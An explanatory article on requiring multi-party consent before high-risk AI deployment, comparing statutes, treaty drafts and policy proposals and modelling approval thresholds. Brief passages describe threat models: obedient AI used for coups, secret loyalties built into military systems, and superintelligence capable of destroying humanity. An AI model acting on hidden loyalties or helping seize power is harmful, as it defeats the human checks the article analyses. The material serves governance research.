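# Requiring cross-party or multi-stakeholder consent before high-risk AI deployment

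## What a consent requirement for AI deployment is

A consent requirement is a rule that an action may not go ahead until named parties, or a set number of them, have agreed. Constitutions have long used such rules for decisions that are hard to undo. The US Senate must consent to treaties and to the president's choice of department heads, and most countries make it harder to amend the constitution than to pass a law. Some lawyers and researchers now propose consent requirements for the riskiest uses of artificial intelligence. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the US executive branch be required to win a vote of Congress before it uses advanced AI in fields such as criminal investigation and prosecution. In this debate, deployment means putting a system to real use, as opposed to building or testing it, and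 the deployer is the government or company that wants to do so.

### The four choices

A consent requirement has to specify who must agree, how many of them, what happens if they don't agree (the default), and which deployments it covers. A 2003 US statute specified all four for a system much like those now under discussion. The system was Total Information Awareness, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* describes its aim as searching financial, travel and communications records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. The programme caused an outcry over privacy, and Congress responded with a restriction that Senator Ron Wyden had proposed. The privacy group EPIC keeps a copy of the text, *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*.

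Under this restriction, no federal agency could deploy the programme, or any component of it, unless Congress passed both a specific authorisation and a specific appropriation. The secretary of defense also had to tell Congress beforehand exactly what the agency meant to deploy and what data it would use. Since the authorisation had to be a law, the parties to the decision were the House, the Senate and the president, and an ordinary majority in each chamber was enough if the president signed.

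The rule also covered successor programmes and components that had moved to another agency, so renaming or transferring the software would not avoid it. It did not cover lawful military operations abroad, or foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people other than "US persons", a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents.

The rule for research on the same programme was less strict. Funding would stop after 90 days unless three senior officials delivered a joint report, or the president certified in writing that the report was not practicable and that a halt would endanger national security. The president could therefore keep research funded without the agreement of other people, which deployment required.

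The default is the easiest of the four choices to overlook. British ministers write many detailed regulations under powers that Parliament has given them. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* reports that around 75 per cent of these go through the "negative procedure", in which a minister signs the regulation and it stands unless either House of Parliament votes it down, usually within 40 days. The House of Commons last did so in 1979, according to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*. This must be partly because the regulations are routine, but the default also contributes, because an objector has to secure a debate, which is not guaranteed, while the minister only has to wait. If an AI system could go live unless a legislature objected within 40 days, legislators would have the same votes as under a consent requirement but, judging by the British record, far less control.

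### From one person's decision to unanimity

A rule's threshold is the number of approvals it requires, written *q* of *n*, meaning *q* approvals from *n* voters or parties. The usual rules are listed below.

| Rule | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person's decision | 1 of 1 | A British minister signs a regulation |
| Majority | More than half | Five of the nine US Supreme Court justices decide a case |
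| Supermajority | A set share above a bare majority, such as three fifths or two thirds | Two thirds of the US senators present approve a treaty |
| Concurrent consent | Separate agreement from each of several blocs | The House and the Senate each pass a bill |
| Unanimity | *n* of *n* | All twelve jurors convict |

Concurrent consent doesn't fit neatly in the sequence, because it depends more on which blocs the votes come from than on how many there are. A bloc is a group with shared interests, such as a party, a branch of government, a country or a workforce. Suppose one party holds 67 seats in a chamber of 100 and another holds 33. With a two-thirds threshold, the larger party can approve anything by itself. If the rule instead requires a majority within each party, 51 votes are enough when 34 come from the larger party and 17 from the smaller. But 83 votes fail when they come from all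 67 members of the larger party and only 16 of the smaller. This rule makes the smaller party a veto player, a body that can block the action by itself.

Consent rules often mix these types. In the Council of the European Union, most laws pass when the governments of at least 55 per cent of member countries vote in favour and those countries hold at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

### Consultation, licensing and human oversight

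Consultation is weaker than consent because the deployer may ignore the answer. EU law uses both, and EUR-Lex's *Special legislative procedure* explains the difference. When a treaty requires the European Parliament's consent, the Parliament can accept or reject a proposal but not amend it, and the Council cannot override a rejection. When the treaty requires only consultation, the Council must wait for the Parliament's opinion but may then disregard it. A duty to consult can reveal facts and objections, but it cannot block a deployment, and it delays urgent deployments as long as reckless ones.

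Licensing against a technical standard is stricter than consultation, but it allows refusal on narrower grounds than a consent requirement does. For the purposes of Article 6 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a "conformity assessment" is the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils a list of requirements. An assessor who merely dislikes the system's purpose has no requirement to cite against it. A party whose consent the law requires can refuse for reasons not set out in advance. O'Keefe thinks this is a large part of the appeal, because legislators cannot foresee every design choice that matters but can judge a particular system, much as senators judge a nominee at a confirmation hearing. However, legislators can also refuse out of spite or to extract a favour on another bill.

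Licensing also requires a written standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. They published one in October 2026 and were still drafting the rest.

Consent also differs from having a person, usually employed by the deployer, approve each action of a running system. Consent comes before the system goes into use and settles whether it runs at all. The AI Act treats human oversight as a separate duty. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the European Commission's draft guidelines, notes that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The distinction also matters in practice, because an official who signs warrant applications one by one may find nothing wrong with any of them and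 never notice that every suspect belongs to the same political party. The parties can combine the two safeguards by consenting on condition that a human signs off on each warrant.

### System A and System B

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the problems a consent requirement must address. System A merges government data to identify suspects for prosecution. It is based on O'Keefe's example of an AI system that combines records agencies already hold lawfully or can buy, from mortgage applications to security-camera footage. The system then identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants to investigate further and decides whether to recommend prosecution. O'Keefe expects such a system to find thousands of unnoticed crimes. With that many offenders to choose from, a malicious government could search its opponents' files but not its allies', and a defendant who suspected this would have great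 difficulty proving it in court.

System B defends a power grid against a cyberattack in progress. Intruders are inside the operator's network and have begun to cut supply. System B can find and isolate the controllers they have taken over faster than any engineer could. Hospitals and water pumps lose power while people deliberate. But software with the authority to disconnect parts of a grid can also cause a blackout.

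Both systems are high-risk in the sense that matters for consent, because they could do large harm that is hard to reverse, or give somebody power to abuse. The AI Act uses the term more broadly. Statewatch's *Annex I*, an extract from the Act, lists software that filters job applications, watches for cheating in exams or prices life insurance, and hardly anyone wants a legislature to vote on each of those. The Act also has exclusions. System A would probably count as high-risk under the Act, since the examples in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* include software that profiles people to identify suspects, but the EU AI Act's *Recital 24* excludes anything used for national security. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* leaves out a tool that only monitors a grid's network for intruders, but System B might still count because it acts on the grid.

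The two systems differ in how much harm a delay would cause. A discretionary deployment is one that the deployer wants but could postpone without serious harm to others, and System A is discretionary in ordinary times. A threat response, such as System B, is meant to prevent serious harm that is under way or close. A deployment in either category may or may not be a good idea. It might be right to approve a carefully limited System A after six months of argument, and to refuse a badly tested System B even during a power failure.

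Now suppose the government proposes System A in the week after a terrorist attack. Ministers warn of a second cell and argue that they can find it in time only with the merged data. The software and the scope for abuse are the same as before. The only change is the claimed danger of waiting, which may be real.

Total Information Awareness came close to this case. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, DARPA set up the office that ran it, to develop tools that would detect and warn of terrorist plots. But DARPA's timetable, as recorded by the Congressional Research Service, put an integrated prototype three to five years away. Waiting a few months for a vote could hardly have mattered on that schedule. How soon a system could work is a fair test of whether it answers an emergency. System B passes that test, but many systems proposed after a disaster would not.

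### False approval and false refusal

A false approval lets through a deployment that the parties should have refused. For example, they accept System A as a counter-terrorism measure, and the government uses it against the opposition. A false refusal blocks or delays a deployment that they should have allowed. If the parties vote for System B three days after the blackout, the delay makes this a false refusal, even though they all voted yes. Raising the threshold usually makes false approvals rarer and false refusals more common.

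Even afterwards it can be hard to tell which error somebody has made. *Congress Should not Prematurely Short-Circuit the Total Information Awareness Program*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in effect accused Congress of a false refusal. It argued that legislators had overreacted to civil liberties concerns, and that the research might yet give agencies a powerful and safe way to find terrorists. The project later ended, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* notes, so nobody found out what the finished system would have caught. False approvals are in principle easier to see because they have victims, though the victims of a selective prosecution may never learn how the state chose them.

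In 2003 the Congressional Research Service imagined a database of a million entries, 5,000 of them terrorists, and assumed that the tools would flag 30 per cent of the terrorists and 30 per cent of everybody else. Investigators would then have to check 300,000 suspects to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 for each one. The Service called these assumptions optimistic, but picking 30 per cent of the names at random would work just as well. If the tools flagged only 1 per cent of everybody else, the list would shrink to 11,450 names, fewer than eight for each terrorist found. A legislator who had to vote on System A after an attack would want to know this false-alarm rate more than almost anything else, and the deployer is best placed to measure it. DARPA, which was running the trials then under way, maintained that fears about false leads were exaggerated because its system would tag a suspect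 only after several checks.

The deployer also chooses how to describe the system. DARPA renamed the programme from Total Information Awareness to Terrorist Information Awareness, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group that firmly opposed the programme, urged its audience to look critically at officials' descriptions of it. The new name was accurate enough, since terrorism had been the stated target from the start, but it drew attention away from whose records the system would search.

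Secrecy adds to the advantage. The research group Forethought observes in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee military, intelligence and police work, much of which is classified. O'Keefe warns Congress against depending on the executive branch's technical bodies for information and would give it its own research office. Such an office needs time to test what it receives, and there may be no time in the case of System B. Forethought concedes that safeguards in general may slow adoption, and takes that drawback seriously because a democracy also has to survive competition from abroad.

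The central question about consent requirements is therefore whether one rule can block System A and allow System B when the deployer describes the case and controls much of the information about it. If the other parties accept that description without checking it, the deployer can get System A approved by presenting it as similar to System B, but if they check first, the grid may fail before they finish.

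## Proposals to require broad consent for AI deployment

Of the current proposals, O'Keefe's fits System A most closely. It addresses much of the problem before any vote by specifying which systems need one. Other proposals divide the power to consent among countries, senior officials or companies. Some of these concern building AI more than using it, on the view that a sufficiently capable system is dangerous from the moment it exists.

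### A separate vote for each system

Congress would begin with a statute listing "Protected Use Cases", the areas of government work in which it wants a say over AI. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home, and would leave many agencies out entirely. The statute would forbid AI in the listed areas by default. O'Keefe compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars regular military forces from domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

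The statute would also approve some things in advance. Narrow AI, meaning software built for a limited task, could probably go ahead, because it is unlikely to replace officials on a destabilising scale. So could testing and development, since an agency can't describe a system precisely until it has built and tried one. O'Keefe would give agencies a generous budget for prototypes, partly to attract companies that might otherwise fear that the finished system would be refused. The law would have to stop agencies from deploying a system and calling it a test, which O'Keefe thinks is manageable to draft. It may be harder for System A, because the obvious way to test whether the software identifies real suspects is to run it on real people's records.

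Once a system was ready, the president would send Congress a report describing the AI models and their safeguards, the test results, who may operate the system and for what purposes, and which changes the agency may make later without asking Congress again. After negotiation and amendment, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill exempting only that deployment from the ban. Congress could allow a small deployment at first and widen it later. It could also add a sunset clause, which ends the approval on a set date unless Congress renews it, or make any breach of the conditions cancel the approval.

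O'Keefe's proposed research office would have separate majority and minority staff, plus some shared nonpartisan experts. The majority party would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. Staff with security clearances could examine classified systems. This would partly solve the information problem, because the opposition would get technical advice from people it trusts. But O'Keefe expects the staff to rely heavily on tests run by outside evaluators and by the executive branch itself, so the deployer would still supply much of the evidence.

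System A clearly falls within the Protected Use Cases. System B does not, because defending a power grid isn't on O'Keefe's list, and the system might count as narrow AI anyway. The proposal therefore separates the two by subject, so nobody has to judge how urgent either is. This becomes a problem when a deployment in a protected area is urgent. O'Keefe provides no emergency exception, so even in the week after a terrorist attack, the government could lawfully deploy System A only by passing the same bill it would need in ordinary times.

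### The argument for asking Congress

O'Keefe starts from the premise that human officials restrain a president. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and interests, must obey the law, and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have strong reasons to resist an abusive order.

O'Keefe's next premise is that AI could remove this restraint. A government could have a system built to obey completely, without fear of prosecution or concern for its reputation. One AI system may also eventually do the work of a whole department, so it could do more damage than a single corrupt official. O'Keefe infers that designing such a system would matter at least as much as choosing a department head, which already requires the Senate's consent.

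Another option is to write strict rules in advance. O'Keefe supports such rules and has argued elsewhere for AI systems that refuse to break the law. But a system that obeys every law can still exploit loopholes, which is a further reason for legislators to judge each system separately.

These premises make a good case for requiring approval from someone outside the executive branch, but a weaker one for choosing Congress, since a court or an independent agency could also judge one system at a time. O'Keefe chooses Congress mainly for democratic reasons, arguing that elected representatives should agree before the government uses AI in work that can deprive people of life, liberty or property.

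O'Keefe takes the objection about gridlock most seriously. Congress is polarised and often fails to act, so the requirement might cripple the government's ability to use AI at all. O'Keefe grants that this worry is reasonable but replies that automating the executive branch is unlikely to go well without more aggressive oversight. Early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in defence procurement.

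This reply shows why oversight is needed, but not that Congress can provide it. O'Keefe admits that the new research office is "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber". If Congress never voted, carefully limited systems would be blocked along with reckless ones, causing many false refusals. Advance approval for narrow AI would reduce the damage. A Congress too paralysed to approve any deployments would also struggle to pass the ban in the first place.

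### Why an ordinary bill usually needs both parties

The need for votes from more than one party comes from the Senate filibuster, not from O'Keefe's proposal itself. The filibuster lets senators prolong debate on most bills until three fifths of the Senate, normally 60 of 100, vote to end it, after which the bill needs only a majority. A party with 53 seats, as the Republicans had after the 2024 election, needs seven votes from outside the party to end debate. Some budget bills are exempt, but a law that only authorised an AI system would be unlikely to qualify.

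The 60-vote rule was still in place in late November 2026, although President Trump had spent the summer urging Senate Republicans to abolish it. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported that some senators were putting their positions in writing. Raw Story's *John Thune drops hammer on Trump's push to rewrite Senate rules* (2026) reported that Thune, the majority leader, resisted Trump's demand. The Republicans then lost the Senate in the midterm elections. Just The News' *Democrats may have accidentally triggered Republicans to abolish filibuster* raised the possibility that they would abolish the rule before handing over control. On 21 November, RealClearPolitics' *The Senate Filibuster Hangs By a Thread* (2026) linked to a column by Rich Lowry that defended the rule for forcing bipartisan compromise.

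The Democrats take over on 3 January 2027. Raw Story's *This fix would force Trump into a suicidal move* (2026), a strongly partisan article, put them at least four votes above what they need to abolish the filibuster. That implies about 55 seats, so they would still need around five Republicans to pass an ordinary bill while the filibuster remains.

A simple majority of senators can abolish the filibuster, and a party that held the presidency and both chambers could then approve System A by itself. A party with 60 senators could do so even now. Yet the danger of selective prosecution of opponents is greatest when one party controls the government. Congress could write a cross-party requirement into O'Keefe's statute, but a later Congress could repeal it with another ordinary bill, so the requirement would be only as secure as the Senate's own rules.

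### Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a joint project whose voting rule would require the consent of separate blocs. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

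Only countries could vote, in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, broadly those that do not train the most advanced AI without permission. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals.

Under MacAskill's proposal, most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold by itself. MacAskill accepts this because it speeds up decisions and makes American participation more likely. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

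The United States could always block a deployment, because everybody else together holds at most 48 per cent. Any four of the eight other founders could also block one, since only five founders would then be left in favour. For example, New Zealand, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands could stop a deployment that the United States and every other member wanted, even though the four would hold only 7.5 per cent of all shares if the eight own equal shares.

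The coalition needed for approval depends on who buys the shares for sale, because shares sold to companies carry no votes. MacAskill also leaves unclear whether the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing would carry votes. The table again assumes that the eight smaller founders own equal shares.

| Voting shares held outside the nine founders | US share of the vote | Smallest coalition that can approve a deployment |
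|---|---|---|
| None | 52 of 67, or 78% | The US and any five other founders |
| The 10 points set aside for countries in good standing | 52 of 77, or 68% | The US and any five other founders |
| Those 10 points and all 23 points for sale, bought by countries | 52 of 100, or 52% | All nine founders, or the US with five founders and about 5.3 points from elsewhere |

The United States alone has two thirds of the votes whenever the voting shares add up to 78 points or fewer. In such cases, only the requirement for six founders prevents it from deploying a model unilaterally. But the draft treaty text in MacAskill's appendix leaves out that requirement, so two thirds of the votes is enough. Under that version, the United States could make every deployment decision by itself if companies bought most of the shares on offer.

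MacAskill would also enforce the rule physically. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could run a model until six founders agreed to unlock it. Chips that need signed permission to operate would serve a similar purpose.

MacAskill's proposal requires consent to release a model, rather than to use it for a particular purpose as in O'Keefe's. Once the members had released a general-purpose model, a government might use it for System A and a grid operator for System B without another vote. The members could limit this through the model's rules of behaviour, which also need a two-thirds vote. But if System B depended on an unreleased model, the operator would have to wait for at least six governments to approve its release, because the design has no emergency exception. MacAskill lists slow decision-making among the main drawbacks and describes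 the specifics of the design as "almost certainly off-base".

### A technical body that acts before the veto

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that is meant to combine fast action with a veto for each major power. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI likely to cause human extinction.

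The treaty's limits apply mainly to training, the process that creates a model, and depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses. Countries would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little below the scale of leading models in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. Existing models could stay in use on monitored chips, so a government could build System A or System B from one of them without approval.

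An Executive Council would sit above the inspectors, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would decide by consensus on matters including inspections of suspected sites, sales of chip-making equipment between member countries, and amendments to the treaty. Each Council member could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the treaty from day to day. That body would adjust the training limits, keep a list of permitted training methods, and grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

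The technical body's director-general could immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters, or the boundaries of banned research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This emergency exception mostly serves to restrict AI faster, and would do little for a grid operator who needed permission to switch on an AI system.

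The 30-day default can also work against caution. Suppose researchers find a way to train dangerous models with less computation, and the director-general lowers the limit. If either power then withholds approval, the old, looser limit returns. That limit also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that once took nine times as much computation. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend.

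Requiring consensus also creates a problem for inspections, because a Council member suspected of cheating could refuse to approve an inspection of its own site. Yet under the treaty, a single country with credible evidence of a banned project could sabotage or bomb the facilities without the Council's prior agreement. Such action would have to be proportionate and a last resort, and the Council would review it afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that countries will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that an explicit threat deters violations.

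### Officials and companies as a check on each other

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a president, general or company executive might use obedient AI to seize power. It recommends that no individual should control enough military AI to do so, and considers ways to divide control among separate parties within a single country. Orders to AI-controlled forces could pass down the normal chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines. Alternatively, several high-ranking officials would have to approve an order to a larger force, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

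Higher-stakes decisions would need more approvals, so a major change in strategic objectives could require more officials than a routine order. The report suggests a similar rule inside AI companies, where certain sensitive research could need explicit permission from several people, and projects that use more computing power could need more signatures. Forethought also considers letting such research proceed by default, with logging and later review, which avoids delay but can catch an abuse only after it has happened.

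The report gives no numbers, but the signers' independence would matter more than their number. Requiring five officials to approve an order may provide little more protection than requiring one if the president can dismiss all five. A judge with secure tenure is a better safeguard, though probably a slower one.

Companies and governments could also hold vetoes over each other. Forethought recommends contracts that let either side refuse particularly dangerous projects or deployments, and considers this promising because contracts are relatively easy to put in place. It adds that regulation could require AI developers to seek approval for some deployments. The two sides may have very unequal bargaining power, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests. Forethought also wants armed forces to buy from several AI developers, so that no single company can build a secret loyalty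 into all of their systems. This is sensible, but it weakens each company's veto, because if one supplier refuses, the government can go to another.

### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a much wider consent requirement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can be kept safe and under control, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories in October 2025 ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures.

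The statement does not specify who would decide when the two tests have been met. That is understandable in a petition, which its organisers meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, but a law would need to be more precise.

A government could appoint an expert panel to apply the scientific test, but the choice of members might determine the result. Researchers at AI companies know the most about the newest systems and often have a financial stake in approving them. A survey would avoid the need to choose a panel, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as agreement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62 per cent put the chance lower, which under a three-fifths threshold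 would count as official agreement that the danger is below 10 per cent. Hardly anyone would call that a consensus on safety, so the law would have to specify what share of scientists must agree and on what level of risk.

Public support is easier to measure but just as hard to define. Thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports polling by the statement's organisers, in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent backed the status quo. A poll could be repeated every year, but its result may change with the wording, and a government could commission several and publish the most favourable result. A referendum would have more authority, but only in the country that held it, while superintelligence could affect everyone. If a legislature certified public support on voters' behalf, the United States would again need a vote in Congress,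 subject to the 60-vote rule.

Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one way to implement such a ban. It gives the final decision to the Executive Council, so the United States and China would jointly judge whether the science was good enough, and the public would have no direct say.

### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill contains no test for ending the ban, so Congress would decide when to repeal it, which would probably take 60 votes in the Senate.

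The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the draft treaty's. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The libertarian magazine Reason objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, citing the sponsors' own account of current systems (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours technological innovation, is more concerned about false refusals. Its statement argues that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). How much would be lost depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, since a ban confined to systems able to destroy humanity would not affect most useful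 AI.

For other advanced AI, the bill would pause development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval before deployment. A board of experts would advise the department but could not overrule it. This licensing system would have one approver, an executive department whose head the president could normally dismiss. The department could restrain a company, but it would be a weak check on a president who wanted System A. The president would also have great influence over how long the pause lasted, because it could not end until the department had staff and rules.

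Cappelletti gave the bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. The coming change of majority may help, but opponents would still have the filibuster.

### The proposals compared

The table leaves out the ordinary steps by which governments would adopt each proposal.

| Proposal | Who consents | Threshold | Default | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe: government AI | House, Senate and president | A majority in each chamber, usually after 60 senators end debate; two thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto | No AI in protected areas, apart from classes approved in advance | None |
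| MacAskill: international AGI project | Voting countries, with a separate count of founders | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | No deployment | None |
| Scher and colleagues: draft treaty | The US and China, at first | Both must agree | Large training runs stay banned and medium ones cannot start; existing models stay in use | Technical body may change some limits for 30 days; a country may act alone against a banned project |
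| Forethought: preventing coups | Several officials; company and government under a contract | No fixed number, but more approvals for higher stakes | The order or deployment does not go ahead | None |
| Future of Life Institute: Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public, with no named certifier | "Broad" consensus and "strong" buy-in | No development of superintelligence | None |
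| Sanders and Casar: superintelligence | Nobody, unless Congress repeals the ban | None | Permanent ban | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Sanders and Casar: other advanced AI | A new federal department | One approval | Development pauses until rules exist; after that, no deployment without approval | None in the sponsors' summary |

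## How the number of approvals affects mistakes

The proposals differ widely in how many approvals they require, from one federal department in the Sanders and Casar bill to six of nine founding countries in MacAskill's project. The effect of the number is easiest to see when all reviewers want the same outcome and disagree only because each can misjudge the evidence. This is a simplified case, since parties with conflicting interests behave differently.

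### Five reviewers

Suppose five reviewers examine a proposed AI deployment. Each approves 80 per cent of good deployments (those that should go ahead) and 30 per cent of bad ones. Their mistakes are independent, so an error by one reviewer makes an error by another no more likely.

All five will approve a good deployment with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Exactly four will approve it with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41 per cent, because any of the five could be the one who refuses. A rule requiring four of the five to approve therefore lets through 74 per cent of good deployments. The same arithmetic gives the other figures.

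| Threshold | Good deployments that pass | Bad deployments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 83.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 47.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 3.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.2% |

Requiring all five reviewers to approve, instead of four, almost eliminates false approvals, but it raises false refusals from 26 per cent of good deployments to 67 per cent. With the same five reviewers, changing the threshold cannot reduce both types of error.

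*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares the two extremes. In a polyarchy, any unit can accept a project by itself. In a hierarchy, every level must approve it. Polyarchies accept more of the bad projects, and hierarchies reject more of the good ones. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible. But they were writing about economic projects in general, and an economy can survive many failed investments more easily than a democracy can survive one System A in the wrong hands.

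Reviewers in a hierarchy also examine a project one after another, and the first refusal ends the process. With the five reviewers above, a bad deployment would need 1.4 reviews on average and a good one 3.4, which saves work. But a deployment that passes has to wait for all five reviews. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, point out that this delay is longest in a hierarchy and shortest in a committee whose members all review at once. If each review of System B took an hour, a committee could approve it in one hour and a hierarchy in five. O'Keefe's bill has the slower design, because it would go through the House, the Senate and the president largely in turn.

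### The best threshold

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how many approvals to require. If half of proposed deployments are good, the odds that one is good are 1 to 1 before review. A reviewer approves 80% of good deployments and 30% of bad ones, so each approval multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or 8/3, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. With five reviewers, three approvals and two refusals give odds of (8/3)³ × (2/7)², or about 1.5 to 1. Four approvals and one refusal give about 14 to 1, and five approvals give about 135 to 1.

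Approval is the better choice when the odds that the deployment is good exceed the harm from a false approval divided by the harm from a false refusal. If a false approval does ten times as much harm, the odds must be above 10, which takes four approvals. If a false refusal does ten times as much harm, the odds need only be above 0.1, and two approvals are enough because they give odds of 0.17.

In general, the best threshold is the smallest number *q* for which

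*O* × (*g*/*b*)^*q* × ((1 − *g*)/(1 − *b*))^(*n* − *q*) > *c*

where *O* is the odds before review, *g* and *b* are a reviewer's chances of approving a good and a bad deployment, *n* is the number of reviewers, and *c* is the ratio of the two costs. Sah and Stiglitz derived an equivalent condition in 1988.

The next table shows the total loss from mistakes under each rule for 100 proposals, half of them good. The less serious mistake counts as a loss of 1 unit and the more serious one as 10.

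| Approvals | Odds of a good deployment after exactly this many | Cost of requiring this many, if false approvals are dearer | Cost of requiring this many, if false refusals are dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 416 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 236 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 84 | 37 |
| 4 | 14 | 29 | 133 |
| 5 | 135 | 35 | 336 |

In ordinary times, System A can wait, so false approvals do more harm than false refusals. The reverse is probably true for System B while the attack continues, because it cannot wait. The two systems therefore need different thresholds. Requiring 3 of 5 approvals for both would cause almost three times as much harm as the best rule for cases like System A, and over a third more for cases like System B. Requiring unanimity is only slightly worse than 4 of 5 for System A, but for System B it causes twelve times as much harm as the best rule.

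The ratio of ten is invented, but four approvals are the right number whenever a false approval is between 1.5 and 14 times as bad as a false refusal. Legislators could therefore disagree considerably about the danger of System A and still agree on the threshold.

Panel members find it much harder to agree on which kind of case they face. Suppose the deployer persuades the panel that System A is a threat response, and the panel lowers its threshold from four approvals to two. If the system is bad, its chance of passing rises from 3 per cent to 47 per cent. Any rule that relaxes the threshold in an emergency carries this risk.

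The quality of the proposals matters as much as the harm from each kind of error. If only one proposal in eleven is good, the panel should require four approvals even when the two errors are equally harmful. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the best threshold is higher when the proposals are worse. In the case of System A after a terrorist attack, the urgency, if real, is a reason to require fewer approvals, but if officials tend to propose worse systems when they are frightened and in a hurry, that is a reason to require more.

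### Larger panels and better reviewers

A larger panel can reduce both errors at once. The classic argument is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet set out in 1785. If each member of a group is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority vote is wrong falls towards zero as the group grows. When each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of five 68 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each member is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only 2 per cent of the time.

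Supermajorities can work in the same way. Sah and Stiglitz observe that errors disappear in a large enough committee as long as the approval threshold, as a share of the members, lies between each member's chance of approving a bad project and their chance of approving a good one. For reviewers like the five above, the threshold can be anywhere between 30 and 80 per cent. That range includes two thirds but not unanimity. Under a unanimity rule, adding reviewers makes good deployments less likely to be approved.

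MacAskill's rule requires approval from six of nine founding governments. If the nine judged as well as these reviewers, and independently, the rule would pass 91 per cent of good deployments and 2.5 per cent of bad ones, which is better on both counts than requiring four of five approvals. Requiring all nine to approve would pass only 13 per cent of good deployments. But each extra reviewer takes time and money, and few people are qualified to test an advanced AI system.

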